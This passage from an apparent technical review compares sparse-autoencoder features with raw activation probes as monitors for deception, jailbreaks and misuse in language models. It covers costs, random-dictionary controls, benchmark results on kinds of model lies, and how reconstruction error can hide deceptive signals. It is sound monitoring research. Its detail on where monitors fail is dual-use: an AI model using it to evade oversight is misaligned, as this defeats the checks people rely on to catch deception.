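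JumpReLU's thresholds are harder to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually switches no feature on or off, so the number of active features stays the same and gradient descent has no gradient to use. The usual remedy is to estimate a gradient from values very close to the threshold.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) changed the penalty in two ways for the newer Gemma 3 models. They penalised the squared difference between the number of active features and a target, and they added a penalty on features that are active too often. When the second penalty was strong, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. They also fine-tuned the finished SAEs on chat conversations with replies generated by the Gemma models. Such fine-tuning could give a builder the kind of specialised dictionary that did best on images.

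### Choosing features and setting the alarm

The features of a trained SAE have no labels. To label one, a program collects the passages that most activate the feature and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. A second call to a language model tests the description. For this test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not, and measured how often the language model could tell them apart from the description alone.

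A feature labelled "deception" may respond to stories about liars but stay at zero when the model itself lies, so it is safer to choose features by testing them on examples. The builder runs the model on texts with and without the target behaviour, averages each feature's value over each group, and keeps the features whose averages differ most. For behavioural traits, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs that read the residual stream and have about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token.

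The simplest monitor raises an alarm when one chosen feature exceeds a threshold. To use several features, the builder can fit a logistic regression to their values. The builder pools over tokens and sets the threshold on harmless traffic in the same way as for a probe.

With so many features to choose from, some will fit the labels by luck. Suppose there are ten bad examples and ten harmless ones. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten examples from 20, so a feature unrelated to the behaviour has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking the ten bad ones highest, assuming no ties. In a dictionary of 131,072 unrelated features, the expected number with this perfect ranking is about 0.7. Real features are often tied at zero, which makes a perfect ranking rarer, but many more features will come close by luck. The builder therefore needs one set of examples for choosing features and another for testing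 the monitor.

### What a one-pass encoder loses

K-SVD used a pursuit algorithm to find each patch's code one atom at a time. An SAE's encoder computes all the feature values in one step, which is faster but less accurate.

The encoder built earlier for the atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) subtracts 1.6 from each inner product and sets negative results to zero. For x = 2c, it correctly reports only c. For x = 3a, the inner products with a, b and c are 3, 0 and 1.8. Subtracting 1.6 leaves 1.4 for a and 0.2 for c, so the encoder reports c although it is absent. Matching pursuit picks a with weight 3 and stops because the remainder is zero.

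No choice of weights solves this for every strength of a and b. The feature for c stays off at every strength of a and b only if its bias is at most zero and its weights have inner products of at most zero with both. But c is 0.6a + 0.8b, so its inner product with those weights is also at most zero, and the encoder never detects it.

TopK with K = 1 gets both cases right. With K = 2, it reports both b and c for x = 2c, because b has the second-largest inner product. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this kind of redundancy to choosing all the features at once instead of one at a time.

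*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an encoder with one linear step followed by a non-linear rule cannot recover every code with two or more active features, even when the correct code is unique. In tests on small artificial datasets, iterative sparse coding produced codes that correlated over 10% more strongly with the true ones than an SAE's did.

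Results on language models are less consistent. O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 activations and had a language model describe the features. Features from an iterative method were about as easy to describe as an SAE's, with median scores of around 0.6 out of 1. The researchers suspect they trained the iterative method poorly. Giving the encoder a hidden layer raised the median to 0.83. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a compromise, an encoder that refines its code in five steps.

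*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents BeFOND, a method that doesn't use an encoder. It repeatedly updates each feature's probability of being active, and lowers it if overlapping features already account for the activation. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues tested BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of about 524,000 features. After training on about 6 million tokens, it matched Gemma Scope's SAEs at detecting concepts, though those had trained on 8 billion.

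BeFOND also trains its atoms with a different rule, designed to speed up the learning of rare features, so the gain may not come from iterative inference alone. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced an SAE's encoder with iterative inference but kept its dictionary, and still recovered the true features poorly. Faster learning of rare features, such as signs of deception, would still be valuable for monitoring.

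### What training costs

Google's two collections of dictionaries show how much computation and storage it takes to cover whole models. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They estimate that the whole collection took over 20% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, while Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15% of the training computation for Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the storage and parameter totals for the second collection.

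| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | All five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27B |
| Number of SAEs | Over 400, or over 2,000 counting different levels of sparsity | About 4,500 to cover every layer, plus others at selected layers |
| Stored data | About 23 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Trained parameters | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

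The figure of 4,500 comes from multiplying 188 layers by three places in each layer, four SAEs per place, and two versions of each model. The collection also includes other kinds of dictionary, some of which span several layers.

A monitor may need only one of these dictionaries. For Gemma 2 27B, whose activations have 4,608 numbers, an SAE with 131,072 features has about 1.2 billion parameters. Training it takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10¹⁹ operations for 8 billion tokens. Running the whole model on the same text to produce the activations takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, seven times as many. Together, the two steps take about 0.02% of the computation needed to train the model on 13 trillion tokens.

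The activations would fill 147 terabytes at 32 bits per number. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs because they wanted to train several SAEs on the same data, and keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as computing them again. For an SAE with 131,072 features, they processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. Korznikov and colleagues trained smaller SAEs, with 73,728 features, on 500 million tokens. Each took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

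Any company that can train a large model can therefore afford to train one dictionary. The cost grows if the builder has to try many layers, dictionary widths and sparsity levels, or retrain the dictionary after each model update.

### What the monitor costs to run

Training happens once, but the monitor has to read every token. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 27.2 billion parameters for the 27B model. At two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, the model needs about 54 billion operations per token, ignoring the extra computation for attention over long texts. The table compares this with several ways of reading one layer.

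| Method | Operations per token | Share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 × 4,608 ≈ 9,000 | 0.00002% |
| 20 chosen SAE features | 20 × 2 × 4,608 ≈ 184,000 | 0.0003% |
| Full encoder with 131,072 features | 131,072 × 2 × 4,608 ≈ 1.2 billion | 2.2% |
| Matching pursuit with 50 steps | 50 × 1.2 billion ≈ 60 billion | 111% |

The full encoder's weights also take up 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Pursuit takes so much computation because each step compares the unexplained part of the activation with every atom. Storing the inner products between all pairs of atoms would greatly reduce the computation in later steps, but would take up 34 gigabytes.

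A monitor can compute just 20 features if the encoder uses ReLU or JumpReLU, which treat each feature separately. TopK needs all 131,072 values to determine which of the 20 are among the largest. Measuring the reconstruction error also requires the values of all the features. A builder could compute the 20 features on all traffic and run the full encoder only on conversations that raise an alarm, but the error would be unknown for the rest.

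Each of the 20 features is a linear probe with a cut-off, except that its direction comes from training for reconstruction, and labels only helped to select the feature.

### Testing against random dictionaries

Before using a dictionary, the builder should check that training improved it. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stay random or close to it. In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms stay random and training adjusts the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random and training adjusts only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, training can move the decoder's atoms, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

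The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token. All versions use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Probing accuracy measures how well one or five features identify properties such as sentiment, language or news topic; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

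| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder in this table uses random atoms with the same covariance as real activations. With atoms drawn evenly from all directions instead, the decoder explained only 43% of the variance, but probing accuracy fell only slightly.

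Language models could also describe the soft-frozen SAE's features almost as well as the fully trained one's (0.88 accuracy versus 0.90). Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they do not claim that SAEs are useless.

Their further claim that the partly random versions "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. With five features, the fully trained SAE misclassified 15% of examples and the best partly random version 20%. At layer 19, the figures were 10% and 17%. Across all the models and layers they tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-feature probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the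 comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that the versions are equal.

The version with a frozen, random encoder is the more relevant control for a monitor, because a monitor reads the encoder's output. The encoder is fully trained in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions. With five features, the frozen-encoder version misclassified 27% of examples. By this measure, training the encoder removed almost half of the errors.

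The soft-frozen atoms are not very random either. The minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, r. It can move to 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r, and so reach a similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The atoms can therefore learn a good deal, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they have almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature. But most of the performance evidently does not depend on this freedom to turn, because raising the minimum to 0.95, which allows a turn of 18 degrees, lowered one-feature accuracy only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

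Their experiment on artificial data raises a more serious concern for monitoring. They combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on the result. Three kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features. If real activations are similar, an SAE trained on general text could easily miss a rare sign of deception. However, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones.

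### Testing against an untrained model

Another control is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of a similar size, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate as those for the trained models, especially for the larger models.

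This is possible because a random model still processes the same word similarly each time. An SAE can find a feature that responds to "exploit", and a language model can easily describe it. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the descriptions were little better than chance.

The description scores do not capture a difference between trained and random models that Heap and colleagues found by measuring the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in random models. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature that responds to many unrelated tokens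 also has high entropy.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one by how well people or programs interpreted their features, and SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, are not necessarily rare in games, whereas many concepts in language are rare.

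None of these tests measures recall on a rare behaviour at a low false-positive rate, which is what a monitor needs. Sentiment and news topics are common and easy to recognise from individual words. A builder can adapt both controls to the real task by training one SAE with a frozen encoder and another on a randomised copy of the model, then choosing features and thresholds for each with the same labelled examples. If the SAE with the frozen encoder catches as many attacks as the fully trained one, training the encoder was unnecessary. If the SAE on the randomised model also catches as many, the monitor is probably detecting words in the prompt, and a text filter might work as well.

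## Which detects deception and misuse more accurately

A dictionary can pass both of these controls and still detect less than a probe that reads the original activations directly. Since 2024, researchers have compared raw probes, which are classifiers that read activations, with SAE probes, which are classifiers that read SAE features. They tested them on prompts about biological weapons, jailbreaks, several kinds of lie and personal data. Raw probes did as well or better in most of these comparisons. SAE probes did better in a few, but some of those advantages shrank when researchers built a better raw probe.

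### Biological weapons and the effect of pooling

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described early experiments at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The training prompts were synthetic, and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been trained on extra biology text.

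On synthetic test prompts, the SAE probes did about as well as the raw probes or slightly better. On a set of human-written prompts, the raw probe for Sonnet was slightly ahead. The gap was largest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On these, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe had 0.90. Bricken and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

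Both kinds of probe had also learned to treat a request for academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless, because such requests mostly came with harmless prompts in the synthetic data. When the researchers added these requests to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each, both probes rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless.

The SAE probes did best on synthetic prompts when they used each feature's highest value over the whole prompt. Bricken and colleagues also took the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, but this puts raw activations at a disadvantage. Suppose that harmful intent shows up as a large value of x − y, where x and y are two coordinates. A harmful prompt has two tokens with activations (2, −2) and (0, 2), and a harmless one has (2, 2) and (0, 0). The highest value of each coordinate is 2 in both prompts, so pooling makes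 them identical. The highest value of x − y is 4 in the harmful prompt and 0 in the harmless one. An SAE with a feature for x − y therefore separates the two prompts, but so does a linear probe on raw activations that scores every token before taking the maximum.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes on raw activations across 60 classification datasets. When both probes read only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised its share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers used an attention probe on the raw activations. Each of these percentages represents 12 datasets or fewer.

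Kantamneni and Engels published a more favourable early post on SAE probes, which they later retitled and corrected. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they built a strong baseline.

The same problem affects an OpenAI study that is more favourable to SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared probes on a version of GPT-4o, using an SAE with about half a million features. SAE probes with max-pooling detected harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions better than probes on the last token's raw activations. The study did not test an attention probe on raw activations, and pooling each raw coordinate separately made the raw probes worse.

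One variation helps explain the gain. It omitted the encoder's cut-off, so each feature was the inner product of a direction and the activation, plus a constant, and it pooled those values. Accuracy was about the same. Because the cut-off makes the code sparse, the improvement came from taking maxima along many directions and using the labels to select the useful ones, not from sparsity. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show whether the directions had to be learned.

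Tillman and Mossing also improved the raw probe without a dictionary. They added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and read the activations when the model was about to answer. This generally worked best with few labels and was comparable to the SAE probe with many. However, it requires the model to process the conversation again.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

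One argument for SAE probes is that they should help most when training data are poor. A raw probe on Gemma 2 9B must fit 3,584 weights. If a few SAE features already represent the right concepts, a probe on them could learn from far fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from detecting toxic messages to guessing whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Using Gemma Scope SAEs, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five methods applied to the model's raw activations, including logistic regression, principal components and small neural networks.

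They tested how much SAE probes help someone who already has the other methods. For each dataset, they picked the raw method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

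| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Eight test sets with changed language, names or difficulty | Often worse than raw logistic regression |

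The result for scarce data is most relevant to deception, because confirmed examples of deception are rare. It is weakest for datasets with only a handful of examples, where most methods get a perfect validation score and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes. If it chose poorly there, that may be more because of the tie-break than the SAE features. However, Kantamneni and colleagues report that probes on raw activations also did better in a direct comparison of the methods.

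The researchers used layer 20 because raw probes did best there, which favours raw probes. But they chose the SAEs and the number of features partly from test scores, which favours SAE probes. The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B, and eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024 showed no statistically significant improvement over time.

In the experiment on shifted inputs, a single feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature's description mentions living rooms and parlours but not this limitation, so an overseer who trusted it would expect the feature to work in any language.

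SAE features did better than raw probes on one set of real labelling errors. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. When three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences by vote, about a quarter of the new labels differed from the originals. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote far more often than a raw probe trained on the original labels did. A probe with thousands of weights can learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, while a single feature has little to adjust beyond its threshold. But the feature and the raw probe were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

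### Harmful requests in new disguises

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to real monitoring, using probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as counting its words.

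The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from training. They expected SAE probes to do better on these new prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the raw probe on new ones.

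The original SAEs were at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half of the gap. Retraining from scratch on conversations did no better, so the mismatch in training data explains only part of the result. A raw probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new prompts, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

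The comparison has two limits. The raw probe's score of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so the test could show that SAE features are worse but could hardly have shown that they are better. The raw probe had also already benefited from the SAEs. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, and they removed this and similar differences before training the final probes.

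Shortcuts of this kind are common in tests of misuse detection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers for malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B and finds that SAE features are also susceptible to dataset shortcuts. If harmful and harmless examples come from different collections, both kinds of probe can learn to tell the collections apart.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the DeepMind results are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He said they test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, so even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not generalise better than a raw probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that if linear probes can do this and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs on practical grounds. This practical argument is the relevant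 one for someone choosing a monitor.

Marks would accept a different experiment as fair, where people use their understanding of the features to choose which to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of their shifted datasets, using a language model to judge each feature by its description. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but failed on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift.

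### Four kinds of lie

Fewer studies make this comparison for deception. Smith and colleagues mention that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried detecting deception with SAE features and found that linear probes on raw activations did better.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* contains the most detailed comparison. It runs the same seven probes on raw activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and on the 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. Google trained the SAE on the pretrained model. The paper trains the probes on 1,000 examples sampled from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

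The tests use four other kinds of lie:

- **False identity:** the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- **Denied knowledge:** the model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task.
- **Wrong choice:** in a harmful context, the model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question that contradicts what it otherwise believes.
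- **Kept secret:** the model denies knowing the user's gender, which its training has taught it to know and conceal.

Each cell below gives the AUROC on raw activations, then on SAE features.

| Probe | False identity | Denied knowledge | Wrong choice | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
| Quadratic | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
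| Two directions, for truth and negation | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Difference of means | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.45 |
| Series of linear probes | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.45 |
| Follow-up question | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Trained on the same kind of lie | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.78 |

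The SAE version scored higher in 6 of the 28 pairs, lower in 17 and the same in 5. Most differences are small, and the paper includes no significance tests. The only large gain with SAE features was for the difference-of-means probe, which rose from 0.53 to 0.63. It had been the weakest raw probe on that test apart from the follow-up question.

But most of the tied monitors don't work. Apart from the last row, nearly all the scores on the last three kinds of lie are close to chance or below it. On denied knowledge, most probes tend to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies, so a lower score there does not mean a weaker signal.

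The last row is more informative about the two bases. In that row, new probes on a follow-up question were trained on half of each test set and did much better on the other half. The SAE features kept nearly all of the accuracy. The main obstacle was therefore the training examples, as in the persona tests by von Klinski and colleagues, and changing the basis did not overcome it.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* also reports recall at a probability threshold of 0.5, where the two bases appear to differ more. The logistic SAE probe detected 86% of false identities and 13% of denials of knowledge, compared with 93% and 32% for the raw probe. These figures are hard to interpret because the two probes can have different false-positive rates. For denied knowledge, the quadratic probe's recall rose from 20% to 36% with SAE features, although its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48. It may have flagged more responses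 overall, including honest ones.

### Personal data and other cases of better transfer

The strongest result in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial system. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. Goodfire could not train on real customer data for privacy reasons, so it trained its probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

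The probes detect personal data from the activations at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire trained its own SAE for that layer, with 32,768 features, on English and Japanese text. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than the raw probes did, including attention probes, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. It also did better in most of Goodfire's tests with deliberately wrong labels. The raw probes did better on English-only synthetic data. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

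Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger. Goodfire's SAE had eight features per dimension, while most earlier ones had 32, so a concept was less likely to be split among several features. The probes also had to judge individual tokens, which reduces the benefit of attention over a whole prompt. And much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

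The type of classifier may have contributed too. Goodfire tried several and kept the best for each basis, which was a random forest for SAE features and boosted decision trees for raw activations. Decision trees compare one coordinate at a time with a cut-off, so their accuracy depends on the basis, while a linear probe's mostly does not. Goodfire also tried logistic regression on raw activations, but it would have been useful to test a non-linear classifier that does not depend on the axes.

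Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text model much smaller than Llama, on the same task. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding half of an item was enough. Tillman and Mossing note that a small moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best probes. Rakuten's system runs Llama only to supply activations, so getting them takes extra compute, although further probes on the same model would add little.

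The table sets the results on new kinds of input side by side.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Better on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Synthetic prompts on biological weapons | Translated and encoded prompts | SAE probe |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight ordinary tasks | Changed language, names or difficulty | Usually raw probe |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful requests with four jailbreaks | Other requests and jailbreaks | Raw probe |
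| Tillman and Mossing | English passages | Passages in other languages | Raw probe |
| *Beyond Liars' Bench* | Fabrications, omissions and exaggerations | Four other kinds of lie | Neither works well |
| Goodfire | Synthetic messages | Real customer messages | SAE probe |

Results across languages are mixed, so SAE features do not always transfer between languages. Both winning dictionaries were trained on text chosen for the task, one with extra biology text and the other with Japanese. This fits the findings from image processing, where specialised dictionaries did best. But these are only two cases, and Smith and colleagues' SAEs did not come out ahead even after fine-tuning on conversations.

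### What a fair test needs

Raw and SAE probes should be compared on the same model, layer and tokens. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the main raw classifier for Llama uses layer 31 and the SAE classifier uses layer 27, the deepest layer with an SAE available, so a difference between their results could come from the layer alone. Each probe should also use the pooling method that suits it, which for raw activations means learned attention or pooling the probe's scores. For agents, the comparison should include raw probes that combine six layers, because these gave Hollinsworth and colleagues their best results.

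For a fair comparison, the SAE should also be trained or fine-tuned on conversations from the same model if the monitor will read conversations. Bricken and colleagues found that even the markers for human and assistant turns affect the result, and that the training data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier should all treat these markers the same way. The comparison should include several SAEs, because a second training run gives different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains five copies of each SAE for its tests on sentiment, emotion and news topics, and compares the chosen features with 20 active features picked at random.

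*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats its feature selection within each fold of cross-validation so that held-out examples don't influence which features are chosen. Held-out examples should not influence the choice of SAE either. Suppose 30 SAEs all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 30 scores will then be about 0.94 on average. Errors on a shared test set are partly correlated, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

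Accuracy should be measured at the threshold the monitor will use. The monitor with the higher AUROC could catch fewer attacks at that threshold, even with a gap as large as the 0.96 against 0.90 on Bricken and colleagues' translated prompts. Suppose monitor A ranks 80% of attacks above every harmless case and scores the other 20% no differently from harmless cases. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B ranks 4% of harmless cases above every attack and the rest below every attack, so its AUROC is 0.96. At a 1% false-positive rate, A catches about 80% of attacks and B catches none.

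Measuring detection at low false-positive rates requires more harmless examples than most of these studies used, plus a separate set for choosing the thresholds. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test has 373 harmless passages, so a detector can raise at most three false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate and none at 0.1%.

The number of attacks also matters, and the most efficient way to compare two monitors is to run both on the same attacks. Suppose that out of 500 attacks, the SAE probe catches 30 that the raw probe misses, and the raw probe catches 15 that the SAE probe misses. The SAE probe's recall is then 3 percentage points higher. If the two were equally good, these counts would typically differ by about √45 ≈ 6.7, so a difference of 15 is moderately strong evidence that the SAE probe is better. The evidence would be weaker if many of the attacks were variants of one jailbreak, since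 a probe would tend to catch or miss them together.

The attacks should include kinds that neither probe trained on, and the experiment should vary how many bad examples the probes get. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear, attention and SAE probes, along with a simple probe that measures similarity to the average of each class. A builder should add a fine-tuned text classifier and the SAE with a frozen encoder to this comparison. If the fully trained SAE catches more new attacks than any of the others at the same false-positive rate across several training runs, the gain probably comes from the learned dictionary.

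## What reconstruction error hides from a monitor

When an SAE probe misses attacks that a raw probe catches, the SAE may have dropped the evidence. An SAE divides each activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e = x − x̂, and its features describe only the reconstruction.

### Splitting a probe's score

A linear probe's score divides in the same way:

w·x + b = (w·x̂ + b) + w·e.

The reconstruction is a bias plus a weighted sum of atoms, so each feature adds fᵢ(x)(w·dᵢ) to the reconstruction's part of the probe score. No feature accounts for the error's part. Suppose a raw probe's average score is 3 on deceptive replies and −1 on honest ones, while the reconstruction's part averages 0.5 and −0.5. The features then account for only 1 of the 4 points between the two groups, and the error accounts for the other 3.

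An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still lose all the information a monitor needs. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and deceptive and honest replies differ only along one direction, which has a variance of 0.5. If half the replies are deceptive, they could all lie at +0.71 along this direction and the honest ones at −0.71, so a probe on the raw activations would separate them perfectly. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance leaves out 10, which is 20 times the variance along this direction. If its reconstruction omits that direction, deceptive and honest replies look alike, and the probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

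Rare behaviours are even easier to lose. If a behaviour occurs on a share p of tokens and moves the activation by a distance g, it contributes p(1 − p)g² to the variance. If the total variance is 100, activations typically lie about 10 from their mean, and a behaviour that moves the activation by 5 on one token in 1,000 contributes only about 0.025% of the variance. Learning a feature for that behaviour would therefore do little to reduce the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimise.

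Such losses can be acceptable in image compression. A compressed passport photograph may lose skin texture and still show who the person is, but a doctor checking the same photograph for melanoma needs the texture.

Some detectors work well on a reconstruction. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) uses SAEs with only 64 features to reconstruct the signal behind PatchCore, a program that finds defects by comparing image patches with normal ones. Using only the reconstruction, without the SAE's error, the detector keeps an average of 96% of its AUROC across 40 categories. This percentage makes the result look better than it is, because random guessing would keep at least 50%. The SAE is also trained to reconstruct the difference that PatchCore scores, so its training objective is unusually close to the task.

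### What the standard measures leave out

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its variance explained,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over tokens. This measure doesn't depend on which directions the error falls in. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have equal error and sparsity but preserve different probes. For example, take the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE halves the first and another halves the second. Both make a squared error of 0.25 with one active feature per activation, but a ridge probe for the first coordinate gets weaker only on the first SAE's reconstruction.

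The other common measure is the rise in the model's prediction loss when x̂ replaces x during a run. It tests whether the model can still use the reconstruction, but it averages over ordinary text. If the replacement raised the loss by 5 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by 0.0005 nats. That would be invisible next to the rises of 0.08 to 0.24 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for standard SAEs on nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

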